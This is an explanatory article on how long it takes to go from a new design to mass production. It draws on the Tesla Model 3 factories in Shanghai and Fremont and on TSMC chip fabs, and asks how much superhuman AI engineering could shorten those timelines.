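# How much superhuman engineering could shorten the path from new design to mass production

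## What has to happen between a working design and mass production

Scale-up is the whole path from a working design or laboratory process to production in volume. It commonly takes years for complicated products such as cars, aircraft and computer chips. A company with one good prototype still needs a factory, machines, trained workers, suppliers, and a process that can make the same good part thousands or millions of times.

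Engineers and economists have long studied these delays because they affect profits and investment. The delays now also matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to design machines better than any human engineer, the time between a design and its mass production will help determine how quickly the physical world changes. That time is divided between thinking, such as planning the factory, tracing faults and deciding what to try next, and physical work, such as pouring concrete, moving freight and running furnaces. How much time better engineering could save depends on how much each takes, and on whether better thinking can change the physical work itself.

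### The steps, in order

At design release, engineers hand over the drawings and specifications that a factory will work from. A prototype has usually worked by then, but the product may still be far from ready for mass production. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* ranks products on ten levels, and a complete prototype that a contractor has made under fairly realistic factory conditions reaches only level 6. The department still expects significant design changes at that level. Design of the production tooling begins at level 7. Level 8 requires a pilot line, a small production line on which engineers find and fix process problems before full production. Level 9 means successful production at a low rate, and level 10 means production at full rate. The levels don't measure time, so moving up one level may take much longer than moving up another.

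Tooling consists of the dies, moulds, fixtures and special machines that serve only one product, so a change to the design can mean remaking the tooling. If an engineer moves a bolt hole after the toolmaker has cut the die, the toolmaker has to cut it again, and parts already made with the old die may be scrap. The Department of Defense's *Manufacturing and Quality Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2025) puts too many engineering changes first in its list of production risks, which also includes unproven processes, poorly understood materials, and switching subcontractors after the process already works.

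A firm also needs a factory building. It can convert an existing plant or build a greenfield factory, on a site with no earlier plant. American manufacturing construction projects worth $100 million or more that finished in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 27.7 months from start to completion, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. Those worth between $10 million and $100 million took 18.4 months. According to the bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology*, owners report the work done each month from start to completion, so these averages exclude planning and anything that happens after construction ends.

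American commercial building projects spend about a year and a half in planning, roughly as long as they spend under construction, according to *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024). Developers abandon nearly half of them before construction starts. The study covers commercial buildings in general, so it is only weak evidence about factories.

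None of these averages is a physical minimum. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, put the construction lead time for new plants at around two years in most industries, which is close to the recent American figures. But Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, used records of more than 100,000 Indian capital projects and found that firms whose banks had cut lending finished their ongoing projects sooner, apparently because they wanted the income sooner. Construction time is therefore partly a choice, though building faster costs more. Their wartime example is the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million.

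Differences between countries support the same conclusion. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new factory usually takes ten to twelve months in China, and sometimes only six to nine, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, and all of these times are with ordinary human engineers.

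While the building goes up, the firm waits for equipment. Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods, including time in a queue. A machine that takes three months to assemble may arrive eighteen months after it is ordered if its maker has fifteen months of earlier orders to fill. Managers therefore order equipment long before the building is finished. A late machine delays production only if it is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the finishing date. If the building is finished even later than the machine arrives, the machine's lateness doesn't affect the schedule.

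Commissioning means installing, testing and adjusting the equipment until the line can produce. Denain and Rivière think that commissioning, developing the process and preparing the workers together matter more in making a factory than the building itself.

At that point the line runs, but usually with a low yield, the share of units started that come out working. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, explain why a process that worked in the laboratory loses yield in a factory. Scientists write the process recipe, the full set of operating instructions, in a laboratory with highly trained staff, small batches and very good equipment. The factory has a regular workforce and large batches, and its machines often cannot hold the tolerances in the recipe. Larger batches cause problems even without the other differences. A chemist who can make 10 grams of a substance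 cannot make 10 kilograms just by multiplying every quantity by a thousand, partly because a vessel of the same shape with a thousand times the volume has only a hundred times the surface through which to lose heat.

Engineers close the gap through learning cycles in which they run the process, measure the result, find the cause of the faults and change the settings. Terwiesch and Xu adopt a rule of thumb from earlier research that each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. By that rule, a line that starts by scrapping 60 percent of its output needs three halvings to reach 7.5 percent and three more to get below 1 percent. Progress looks quick at first and then seems to stall, even though the engineers are working as hard as before.

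The cycles also compete with production for machine time. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, model learning as a series of deliberate experiments run on machines that could otherwise be making goods for sale. Knowledge gained early is worth more because every later unit benefits from it, but lost units also cost the most revenue early on, when a new product tends to sell at its highest price.

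This stage, the ramp-up, is the last part of scale-up and runs from a production line's first saleable output until it reaches its planned rate and quality. It typically lasts 20 to 30 weeks after the launch of a new car model, according to Colledani and colleagues. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, told investors that it takes one to two years for computer chips, on top of two to three years of construction, in remarks that SemiWiki quoted in 2026. Published figures are not always comparable, because some writers count from an earlier point. *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system* (Kim, Glock and Emde, 2021), for example, counts everything from the end of product development.

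Suppliers without spare capacity have to expand too, and each goes through similar steps with its own building, machines and faults. A single missing part can stop the final assembly line. Denain and Rivière judged that if demand for humanoid robots jumped, the first part to run short would be precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint. Current world output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

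Full-rate production is the last step. American defence programmes first go through a stage of low-rate production, often up to 10 percent of the planned volume, in which the contractor has to show that the manufacturing process still works outside the pilot line.

### A time budget

A simple sum captures most of this:

**total time = construction + commissioning + (number of learning cycles × length of each cycle)**

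A hypothetical factory takes 12 months to build and 6 months to commission. Its engineers then need eight learning cycles of 3 months each, or 24 months, so the whole project takes 42 months. Each cycle consists of 1 month of analysis, in which people study the results and debate what to change, and 2 months of processing, in which material moves through the machines. The table shows how the total changes as parts of this schedule get shorter.

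| Change to the plan | Construction | Commissioning | Learning cycles | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 42 |
| No time on analysis | 12 | 6 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 34 |
| Half as many cycles | 12 | 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 30 |
| Both of these | 12 | 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 26 |
| Both, plus faster construction and commissioning | 6 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 16 |

In this example, choosing experiments better saves more time than analyzing results instantly. An AI that analyzed each result in a second, but chose its experiments no better than people do, would save 8 months. One that took as long as people to analyze results, but needed half as many experiments, would save 12. Doing both would save 16 months rather than 20, because halving the number of experiments already removes half of the analysis time. Shortening the learning cycles further would save little more. Even if the AI got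 everything right after a single run of the process, the project would still take 20 months, 18 of them in construction and commissioning.

Superhuman engineers can reduce the number of cycles by finding the true cause of a fault sooner or by designing one experiment that answers several questions. They can also shorten the waiting between steps, when a finished batch sits until somebody has time to look at it. But to shorten a physical step, such as the ten hours a part needs to harden in a furnace, they have to change the process. They might use a different alloy, make the part thinner, run a quick test that predicts the result of a slow one, or add more machines side by side.

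That kind of change also has a drawback. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a factory's knowledge of its process rises with the effort it puts into learning and falls with every change to the recipe, because some of what the workers knew applied only to the old version. They compare this to a pianist who has mastered one piece and at first plays worse on a harder one. A cleverer process with shorter steps may therefore need extra cycles before it runs well. The number depends on what Terwiesch and Xu call disruption, which is greatest where the steps of a process depend heavily on one another. A superhuman engineer might predict more of these disruptions in advance, which would reduce the number of extra cycles.

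The sum assumes the steps happen one after another, but real projects overlap them, and a firm with several identical lines can run several experiments at once. The sum also omits equipment deliveries and supplier expansion, because they normally run alongside the other steps. If either is slow enough, it becomes the critical path, and speeding up the learning cycles would save no time. People disagree about whether the physical steps impose a minimum scale-up time that no amount of intelligence could reduce.

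### Engineering without robots, and with them

Claims about how AI could change these numbers often conflate two assumptions. Superhuman engineering means AI that beats the best human engineers at design, planning and fault-finding, while people still do the physical work, such as pouring concrete, bolting down machines and carrying samples to the microscope. Full automation is the stronger assumption that machines also do all the physical work.

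Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes nearly the same distinction. It describes a stage of human labour under AI direction, in which workers might wear cameras and microphones and receive moment-to-moment advice, and a later stage of fully autonomous robot factories. Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms, and office workers who move into manual jobs. That figure is for an economy's total output and does not carry over to the time budget. A workforce that produces ten times as much does not build a given factory in a tenth of the time, because concrete still has to cure and the walls still have to stand before the roof goes on.

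In the invented example, superhuman engineering alone plausibly cuts the project from 42 months to 26, because those savings come from analysis and from fewer experiments. It could also shorten construction and commissioning somewhat through better schedules and designs that are easier to build. Cutting construction to 6 months and commissioning to 2 would be harder for AI that has to work through human hands, though the Chinese figures show that human crews can build a factory in six months under good conditions. Full automation would add labour that works through the night and would end shortages of skilled workers such as electricians. But it would first require large numbers of robots, and their production would also have to be scaled up. Forethought expects that going from a perfect humanoid robot to millions of them would take years.

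### Delay and growth rate

The time budget gives the delay before one new factory produces anything, not how fast total output can grow. Forecasters usually express that growth rate as a doubling time, which is how long output or the stock of machines takes to double.

Suppose every factory takes two years from start to full rate. A company starts one in January, another in July, two more the following January and four more that July. Two years after the first start, it has one factory at full rate, then two six months later, then four, then eight. Output doubles every six months even though each factory takes two years. Conversely, a firm might build each plant in eight months and still grow slowly because it cannot get enough reducers or customers.

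Denain and Rivière treat the time to build a factory as a latency, during which robot output cannot rise much above its existing trend. They estimate the growth rate after that separately, using other evidence such as past surges in demand.

The separation no longer holds when factories make the machines for further factories. The company in the example could start four plants at once only because someone else could sell it the equipment. If the equipment has to come from the company's own earlier plants, the next wave cannot begin until the last one is producing, and every month of delay lengthens the doubling time. The same would be true of an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought expects such growth to be slower than the growth of AI capability partly because of this lag. A developer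 can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it is trained, while each new robot has to be made in a factory that already exists.

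## Tesla in Shanghai and Fremont: a fast factory and a slow ramp-up

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, has brought the Model 3, a mid-sized saloon, into mass production twice. In 2017 it installed new lines for the car in its existing plant at Fremont, California, and in a battery factory in Nevada. Those lines reached their promised weekly output about six months late. Because Fremont already had a car plant, most of the delay there came from getting the new lines to work. In 2019 Tesla, which by then knew how to make the car, built a factory on an empty site in Shanghai and delivered the first cars less than a year after breaking ground.

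### From bare ground to first cars

Tesla signed an agreement with Shanghai's government in July 2018 and secured the land in October, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). Tesla (2018) had told shareholders that summer to expect the first cars in about three years. The construction permit allowed work from 29 December, according to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, and Tesla broke ground nine days later, on 7 January 2019.

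The first phase of construction took seven months, according to Liao's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line* (2019), and city inspectors passed it on 19 August. On 23 October Tesla announced that it was making complete cars on a trial basis. It delivered the first 15 cars to employees on 30 December, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019), and planned to start delivering to customers in January.

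Tesla planned to make about 3,000 cars a week at first, according to Xinhua's *Top speed at Tesla Shanghai gigafactory* (2019). Reuters (2019) reported a lower goal of at least 1,000 a week by the end of the year. On 3 January 2020 Tesla (2020) announced that the plant had made just under 1,000 saleable cars in total, so it cannot have reached 1,000 in any week. Tesla added that it had demonstrated that the lines could run at more than 3,000 a week, but this excluded battery packs, which the plant had begun to make only in late December. Weekly output passed 5,000 during 2020, according to Tesla (2021).

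Published figures for how long Tesla took to "build" the Shanghai plant differ because they cover different things. The shortest is 168 working days. The subheading of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) presents this as the time from permits to a finished plant, but the article itself ends the period when the electricity came on. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, starts it when Tesla applied for a power supply. So the 168 days cover the grid connection, including a substation and 55 kilometres of cable, not the construction of the whole factory. A plant can have power long before it makes any products. For example, a substation for Toyota's new Lexus factory in Shanghai began operating on 30 April 2026, before mass production there, according to China Daily's *Shanghai substation powers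 up Lexus' EV production plans* (2026).

Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, while Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) gives just under ten. The longest commonly cited figure is 357 days, which DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019) counts from groundbreaking to the first handover of cars. That figure is the best match for construction plus commissioning in the time budget above. It excludes the six months between the agreement and the groundbreaking, and nearly all of the ramp-up.

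### Why Shanghai went quickly

The main reason for the Shanghai plant's speed is probably that Tesla had already launched the Model 3 in the United States. Tesla (2019) described the Shanghai line as a simplified second generation of the Model 3 process, and later credited the plant's speed to lessons from that launch. The line cost about 65 percent less per unit of capacity than the American one, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019).

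Tesla and the city also overlapped steps that other projects do in sequence. Tesla started moving machinery in between April and June, before the building had passed inspection. Inspectors approved the site in stages, with one certificate in August and another in September, and issued the first within three days of Tesla's application, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). Tesla built trial cars while it was still finalizing its manufacturing licence. Lin (2019) reported in *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone* that the power link took less than six months, almost half the usual time for its size. The head of a local development company told Lin that the company had become involved early so it could deal with the project's needs at each stage.

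Much of this speed depended on the Chinese government. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the surprise was how quickly Chinese authorities approved the project. He saw the fast land purchase and the loans from state-owned banks as signs of Beijing's support. By mid-2019, local banks had provided a $510 million credit line, which Tesla expected to cover most of the first phase's cost.

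Local suppliers are a weaker explanation and can't account for much of the plant's speed in 2019. Tesla planned to start using more Chinese parts in 2020, mainly to cut costs, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Local suppliers may have helped the plant grow after that.

An AI planner could copy the overlapping schedule almost anywhere, but it would need the government's support to get an inspector to issue a certificate in three days.

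### A faster plant and a slower one

Tesla has since built another Shanghai factory, the Megafactory, even faster. It makes Megapacks, large batteries for power grids that each store about 3.9 megawatt-hours. The table compares the Megafactory with the car plant. The Megafactory's dates come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* (2024), CnEVPost's *Tesla completes construction of Shanghai Megafactory, begins trial production* (2024) and Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025).

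| Milestone | Shanghai car plant | Shanghai Megafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 29 December 2018 | 13 May 2024 |
| Groundbreaking | 7 January 2019 | 23 May 2024 |
| Trial production | by 23 October 2019 | by 31 December 2024 |
| Start of regular production or first handover | 30 December 2019 | 11 February 2025 |
| Months from groundbreaking to that point | just under 12 | just under 9 |
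| Planned yearly output at first | 150,000 cars | 10,000 Megapacks |

The Megapack was also a proven product, which Tesla had been assembling in Nevada since 2019. When Tesla told the local authorities of its plans, about five months before the groundbreaking, they gave it what China Daily calls a "project service package", which set out the approvals the plant would need.

The Megafactory took less than nine months to build and commission, but it averaged under a quarter of its planned rate over the next five and a half months. It shipped its 1,000th Megapack on 29 July 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory ships 1,000th Megapack to Europe* (2025). That is an average of about 42 a week over its first 24 weeks, against the 192 a week that the plan implies. The rate in July was presumably well above the average, and orders may have limited output as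 much as the machines did.

Tesla's plant near Berlin took much longer. Tesla had chosen the site by January 2020 and expected the first deliveries in 2021, but it didn't deliver any cars until March 2022, more than two years after choosing the site. In Shanghai, Tesla went from securing the land to delivering the first cars in about 14 months. A lack of engineering skill is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same company ran both projects. The projects did differ, though, because Tesla planned to start Berlin with a new kind of battery pack that forms part of the car's structure, with cells Tesla made itself, and much of the work there took place during the Covid-19 pandemic.

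### The Model 3 ramp-up, quarter by quarter

In spring 2017, before the Model 3 went on sale, Tesla promised in its *TSLA Q1 2017 Update Letter* (2017) to reach 5,000 cars a week at some point that year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. The next table compares Tesla's goals with its output, using figures from its shareholder letters. The 2017 figures are deliveries rather than cars built, and the weekly averages are each quarter's total divided by 13.

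| Quarter | Weekly goal at the time | Model 3s in the quarter | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | 5,000 during 2017 | 222 | 17 |
| Q4 2017 | 5,000 by late March 2018 | 1,542 | 120 |
| Q1 2018 | 2,500 by the end of March | 9,766 | 750 |
| Q2 2018 | 5,000 by the end of June | 28,578 | 2,200 |
| Q3 2018 | 6,000 by late August | 53,239 | 4,100 |
| Q4 2018 | 10,000 during 2019 | 61,394 | 4,700 |
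| Q1 2019 | 10,000 during 2019 | 62,975 | 4,800 |
| Q2 2019 | 10,000 during 2019 | 72,531 | 5,600 |

Tesla met its revised Model 3 target by building 5,031 of the cars in the last seven days of June 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *In The Last 7 Days Of Q2, Tesla Produced 5,031 Model 3* (2018). That was nine to twelve months after the first deliveries, compared with the 20 to 30 weeks that Colledani and colleagues give for a typical new car.

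It is also easier to build 5,000 cars in one week than to sustain that rate. Tesla had several weeks of about 5,000 Model 3s in July 2018, but its average over a whole quarter didn't pass 5,000 a week until spring 2019. Some of that delay wasn't caused by the production lines. In the first quarter of 2019, for example, Tesla built about 12,000 more Model 3s than it delivered, so it had little reason to raise output. Still, June 2018 is a generous date for the end of the ramp-up. Tesla never reached 10,000 Model 3s a week in this period, and in July 2019 it was aiming for 10,000 cars a week across all models by the end of the year.

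### What went wrong on the lines

The first bottleneck was a line in Nevada that packs battery cells into modules, four to a car. Outside suppliers had made key parts of the first two of its four zones, and Tesla had to take over both zones and significantly redesign them (Tesla, 2017). Elon Musk, the chief executive, blamed a supplier (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*, 2017).

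In the second zone, Tesla rewrote all of the control software and rebuilt many of the mechanical and electrical parts. Musk told investors in Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) that its engineers had redone 20 to 30 person-years of software in four weeks. The figure can't be exact, since that much work in four weeks would take 260 to 390 programmers at an ordinary pace. Musk's more useful point was that making and installing the new parts took much longer than rewriting the software and depended far more on people outside the company.

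While that work went on, Tesla added semi-automated module lines. By spring 2018 it expected these and the repaired original lines to supply enough modules for 5,000 cars a week, even before a new automated line arrived from its engineering group in Germany.

Tesla told shareholders after the first quarter that it had added "too much automation too quickly" (Tesla, 2018). It brought in manual or semi-automated work on parts of the module line, in part of the system that moves materials, and at two steps of general assembly, where workers and machines fit components into the painted body. Most of the automation stayed, and stamping, welding, painting and battery-pack assembly were still highly automated when Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week.

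After more batteries arrived, the main assembly line at Fremont became the next constraint. It relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars. The lifters often broke down, and Tesla had packed the line so densely that breakdowns were hard to deal with. Instead of waiting for repairs, Tesla put up another assembly line in a tent outside the factory, The Drive reported. The new line was laid out like the one for Tesla's older cars, and Tesla judged its quality and production costs roughly equal to those of the automated line. According to Tesla, the tent made about 20 percent of the Model 3s in the last week of June, so without it the week's total would have been closer to 4,000.

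Tesla also stopped production to clear bottlenecks, for about ten days in the second quarter of 2018 alone. These stops reduced sales, as Terwiesch and Bohn's model of ramp-up would predict, but the weekly production rate more than doubled over the quarter.

### What better planning could have saved

Better engineering could have removed little waste in Shanghai. The power link may have been on the critical path, since trial cars appeared within days of its opening. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Chinese Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply*, the link raised the supply to the level that preliminary production required. Applying for it earlier might have saved a few weeks. Battery-pack production started about two months after trial production of cars, and starting it earlier would probably have helped. The seven months of building work are harder to shorten by planning alone,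 though a design with more prefabricated sections might shorten them.

The possible savings were larger at Fremont and in Nevada, and some didn't require superhuman engineering. The tent worked because Tesla already knew how to run a conventional assembly line. Had it started with one and added robots later, it would probably have avoided most of the trouble in general assembly. Closer checks on the supplier would have exposed the faults in Nevada sooner. Tesla had reason to gamble on automation, since it hoped for lower costs and more output per square metre, but it had no fallback ready when the gamble failed.

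Simulation could have caught other problems. In virtual commissioning, engineers connect a line's real control software to a computer model of its machines and debug the two together before the machines arrive. In Nevada this might have exposed the bad software months earlier. But rewriting the software took only four weeks, so an AI that wrote it instantly would have saved at most that much time. Simulation could have saved far more time on the hardware, but only if it had revealed the design faults before the suppliers made the parts.

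The lifters show both the value of a simulation and its main weakness. In a simplified example, a line has 300 lifters that fail independently, and it stops whenever one is down. If each lifter works 99.9 percent of the time, the line runs 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent, of the time. If each works 99.5 percent of the time, the line runs only about 22 percent of the time. A good engineer with this model would immediately see the danger and use fewer lifters, or leave room for extra parts to collect between stations so that one failure didn't stop the whole line.

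But the reliability figure has to come from running real lifters rather than from the model, because a lifter that works 99.9 percent of the time looks much like one that works 99.5 percent of the time on a drawing. Running ten lifters for a month would give a fair estimate without the whole factory, and would take far less time than rebuilding a finished line. A superhuman engineer would probably do a lot of this, testing the few parts whose behaviour matters most and simulating the rest.

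Some faults appear only when the parts of a factory run together at speed, and they tend to appear one at a time. In autumn 2017 Tesla's welding and final assembly lines had managed about 500 cars a week in short bursts, but the module line supplied too few batteries to push final assembly much harder. As a result, the problem with the lifters became clear only in spring 2018. Tesla handled this better in Shanghai, where it showed that the other lines could run at more than 3,000 cars a week while local battery production was just starting. Testing the lines separately lets engineers work on several bottlenecks at once, so they need fewer learning cycles in a row.

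## Building and starting a leading-edge chip fab

Tesla delivered cars from its Shanghai factory within a year of breaking ground, but advanced chip factories take much longer. These factories, called fabs, turn polished silicon discs called wafers into chips. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) puts the typical building time at two to four years in any country. C.C. Wei of TSMC, which makes advanced chips for companies such as Apple and AMD, told investors that there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

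Wei had used the same phrase three months earlier, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), when an analyst asked about a fab that Elon Musk plans to build, so the phrase was partly a warning to a possible competitor. TSMC's record in Arizona suggests that some of the time it takes to build and start a fab is avoidable.

### Phoenix, Kumamoto and Tainan

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would spend $12 billion on a fab in Phoenix, Arizona. It broke ground in 2021, and about 12,000 construction workers later worked on the site each day, according to Edelen. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) still expected production to begin in 2024. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that TSMC then delayed the start to 2025 because of labour problems, and reached an agreement with the construction unions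 in late 2023.

TSMC's Phoenix factory started making its first engineering wafers, which are used to test a line, in April 2024, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Wafer production underway at TSMC’s Phoenix factory; Q1 earnings beat expectations*. High-volume production began in the last quarter of that year, according to SemiWiki. The labour problems therefore probably delayed production by a few quarters at most.

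The table compares this fab with TSMC's second fab in Arizona, its first in Kumamoto, Japan, and one it has just decided to build in Tainan, Taiwan. Names such as "3 nm" identify a generation of manufacturing technology and don't measure anything on the chip.

| | Arizona fab 1 | Arizona fab 2 | Kumamoto fab 1 | New Tainan fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 3 nm | older, specialised | 3 nm |
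| Announcement | May 2020 | December 2022 | November 2021 | October 2026 |
| Start of construction | 2021 | by December 2022 | April 2022 | – |
| Volume production | late 2024 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | late 2024 | first half of 2028 (planned) |
| Months from announcement to volume | about 54 | about 56 | about 37 | 15 to 20 |

The Kumamoto fab was quicker to build and start than the Arizona fab, but it makes older kinds of chips, such as those for camera sensors, which are easier to produce. According to TrendForce, it started volume production with a good yield.

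The Tainan date, which Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also reports, is more surprising. Wei usually estimates that construction alone takes two to three years, yet TSMC plans to be in production there within about a year and a half of announcing the fab. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement. It also already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan, and has made 3 nm chips in volume since late 2022, so it can draw on experienced staff and contractors and a working process.

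Arizona's fab 2 has been slower for other reasons. Builders raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), and Wei said in April 2025 that construction was finished, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025). But Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, didn't expect the production machines to start moving in until the last quarter of 2026. They were going in by mid-October, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's call with investors. That was about a year and a half after the building was finished.

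Crews had work to do in that time. Once a fab's structure and basic services are complete, they install equipment such as air handling and check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before any production tools arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. But TSMC probably chose part of the wait. It first planned to start production in fab 2 in 2026, postponed it to 2027 or 2028, then moved it up again when customers wanted more chips.

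Chen reported in July 2026 that machines would start moving into TSMC's Arizona fab 3 in September 2027 and that the company was preparing the site for fab 4. TSMC broke ground on fab 5 on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If work on fab 3 began in 2025, as Wei planned, the first machines will arrive roughly two to two and a half years later, compared with almost four years for fab 2. Wei told investors in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona, and stronger demand must also have helped.

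### Construction times by country

VerWey calculated how long 635 greenfield fabs took from the start of construction to the start of production, using an industry database that covers 1990 to 2020. The average was 682 days, or just under two years.

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
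| South-East Asia | 781 |

Fabs in the United States took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwanese fabs averaged 642 and Chinese fabs 675. The American average for the 2010s comes from only 22 fabs, so a few slow projects could have raised it a lot. Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since the 32 largest Chinese fabs, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, averaged 655 days, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

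VerWey partly blames permitting for American fabs taking nine months longer than Taiwanese ones. A 2017 White House report found that air-quality permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, and federal environmental impact statements filed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. But VerWey counts from the start of construction, so permits needed before then can't explain the gap. Federal environmental review didn't delay the start of construction in Phoenix either, because TSMC was still describing that review as a future step in 2024, three years after breaking ground.

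Permits can still slow a fab down later, because engineers constantly change equipment while they debug a line, and each change can need approval. A flexible air permit let Intel make 150 to 200 such changes at a fab in Oregon without a separate review of each, as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. VerWey reports that this saved hundreds of business days.

More recent figures from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, put the time at around 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. TechSpot adds that the figure for Europe is 34 months and that the count runs from permits and design to the start of wafer production. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to permits and to American crews not working around the clock, while TechSpot gives Taiwan's greater experience as the main reason.

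Superhuman engineers could supply much of the missing experience, such as which contractors to book early and in what order to lay thousands of pipes, but they couldn't make human crews work at night.

### Why the machines matter as much as the building

The building accounts for 20 to 40 percent of a new fab's capital cost, according to VerWey. Most of the rest goes to machines that deposit, pattern, etch, clean and measure thin layers on the wafer. An advanced process has more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, and wafers pass through many of the same machines repeatedly. A fab that lacks even one essential type of machine can't finish any wafers.

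The hardest machine to get is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells it. Inside, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the tool works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors to a smoothness of a fraction of a nanometre, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser.

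ASML assembles each EUV machine in the Netherlands, tests it and takes it apart for transport. One machine fills 40 freight containers, which travel on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. ASML's engineers then reassemble it inside the fab, align it and test it on wafers. Many other tools take only hours or days to install and tune, according to Tom's Hardware, but an EUV machine takes months.

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If a large fab needed, say, 16 of them, the machines sold in 2025 would equip three fabs. In 2022 ASML planned to have the capacity to make 90 a year by 2025 or 2026, almost twice what it sold in 2025. Chipmakers probably ordered fewer than it had expected. ASML's suppliers have little reason to pay for more polishing equipment and clean rooms before orders come in, and expanding after that takes time.

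TSMC deals with the queue for equipment by ordering early. In July 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors he expected no bottleneck because TSMC works with toolmakers well in advance. By October he was saying that equipment supply was tight, though TSMC had not cut its plans.

An AI that forecast demand better could help one chipmaker order machines sooner, but it would do much less for the industry as a whole, because moving one company up the queue pushes others back. To shorten the wait for everyone, ASML and its suppliers would have to make more machines, or chipmakers would have to get more out of those they already own. TSMC, for example, is converting machines in Taiwan from 5 nm to 3 nm production, which adds capacity for the scarcer chips without waiting for a new building.

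### Learning from wafers that take three months

Once the machines work individually, engineers have to get them to make good chips together. EMSNow, citing Nikkei, reports that qualifying the lines and ramping up output can take up to a year after the tools are installed, and possibly longer for the most advanced chips. Customers also have to check that their designs work on the new line.

A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced process, which makes starting a fab slow. With 1,000 steps in 90 days, it completes about 11 steps a day. Engineers who waited for each batch to finish before starting the next would get only about four learning cycles a year. The same delay affects fabs that already run well. During the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, even a line with room for more wafers needed months to deliver them.

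They get many more tries from short loops, in which they run only the steps they want to study, measure the result and usually scrap the wafer. Suppose 40 steps form one layer of wiring. At 11 steps a day, the loop takes less than four days, so even with a few days for measurement the team could try new settings every week. But a short loop misses faults that depend on earlier or later steps. A film that looks perfect when it is deposited may crack when a furnace heats it two months later.

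Engineers also try several settings in the same run. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25. At one step, the team can split a lot into five groups of five wafers, give each group a different etching time, and treat all 25 alike for the rest of the process. They can also vary two steps at once, with five settings for each, so that each of the 25 wafers gets a different combination. But with only one wafer per combination, engineers can easily mistake damage from a stray dust particle for the effect of a bad setting. A superhuman engineer should be much better than people at choosing which combinations to try and how often to repeat them.

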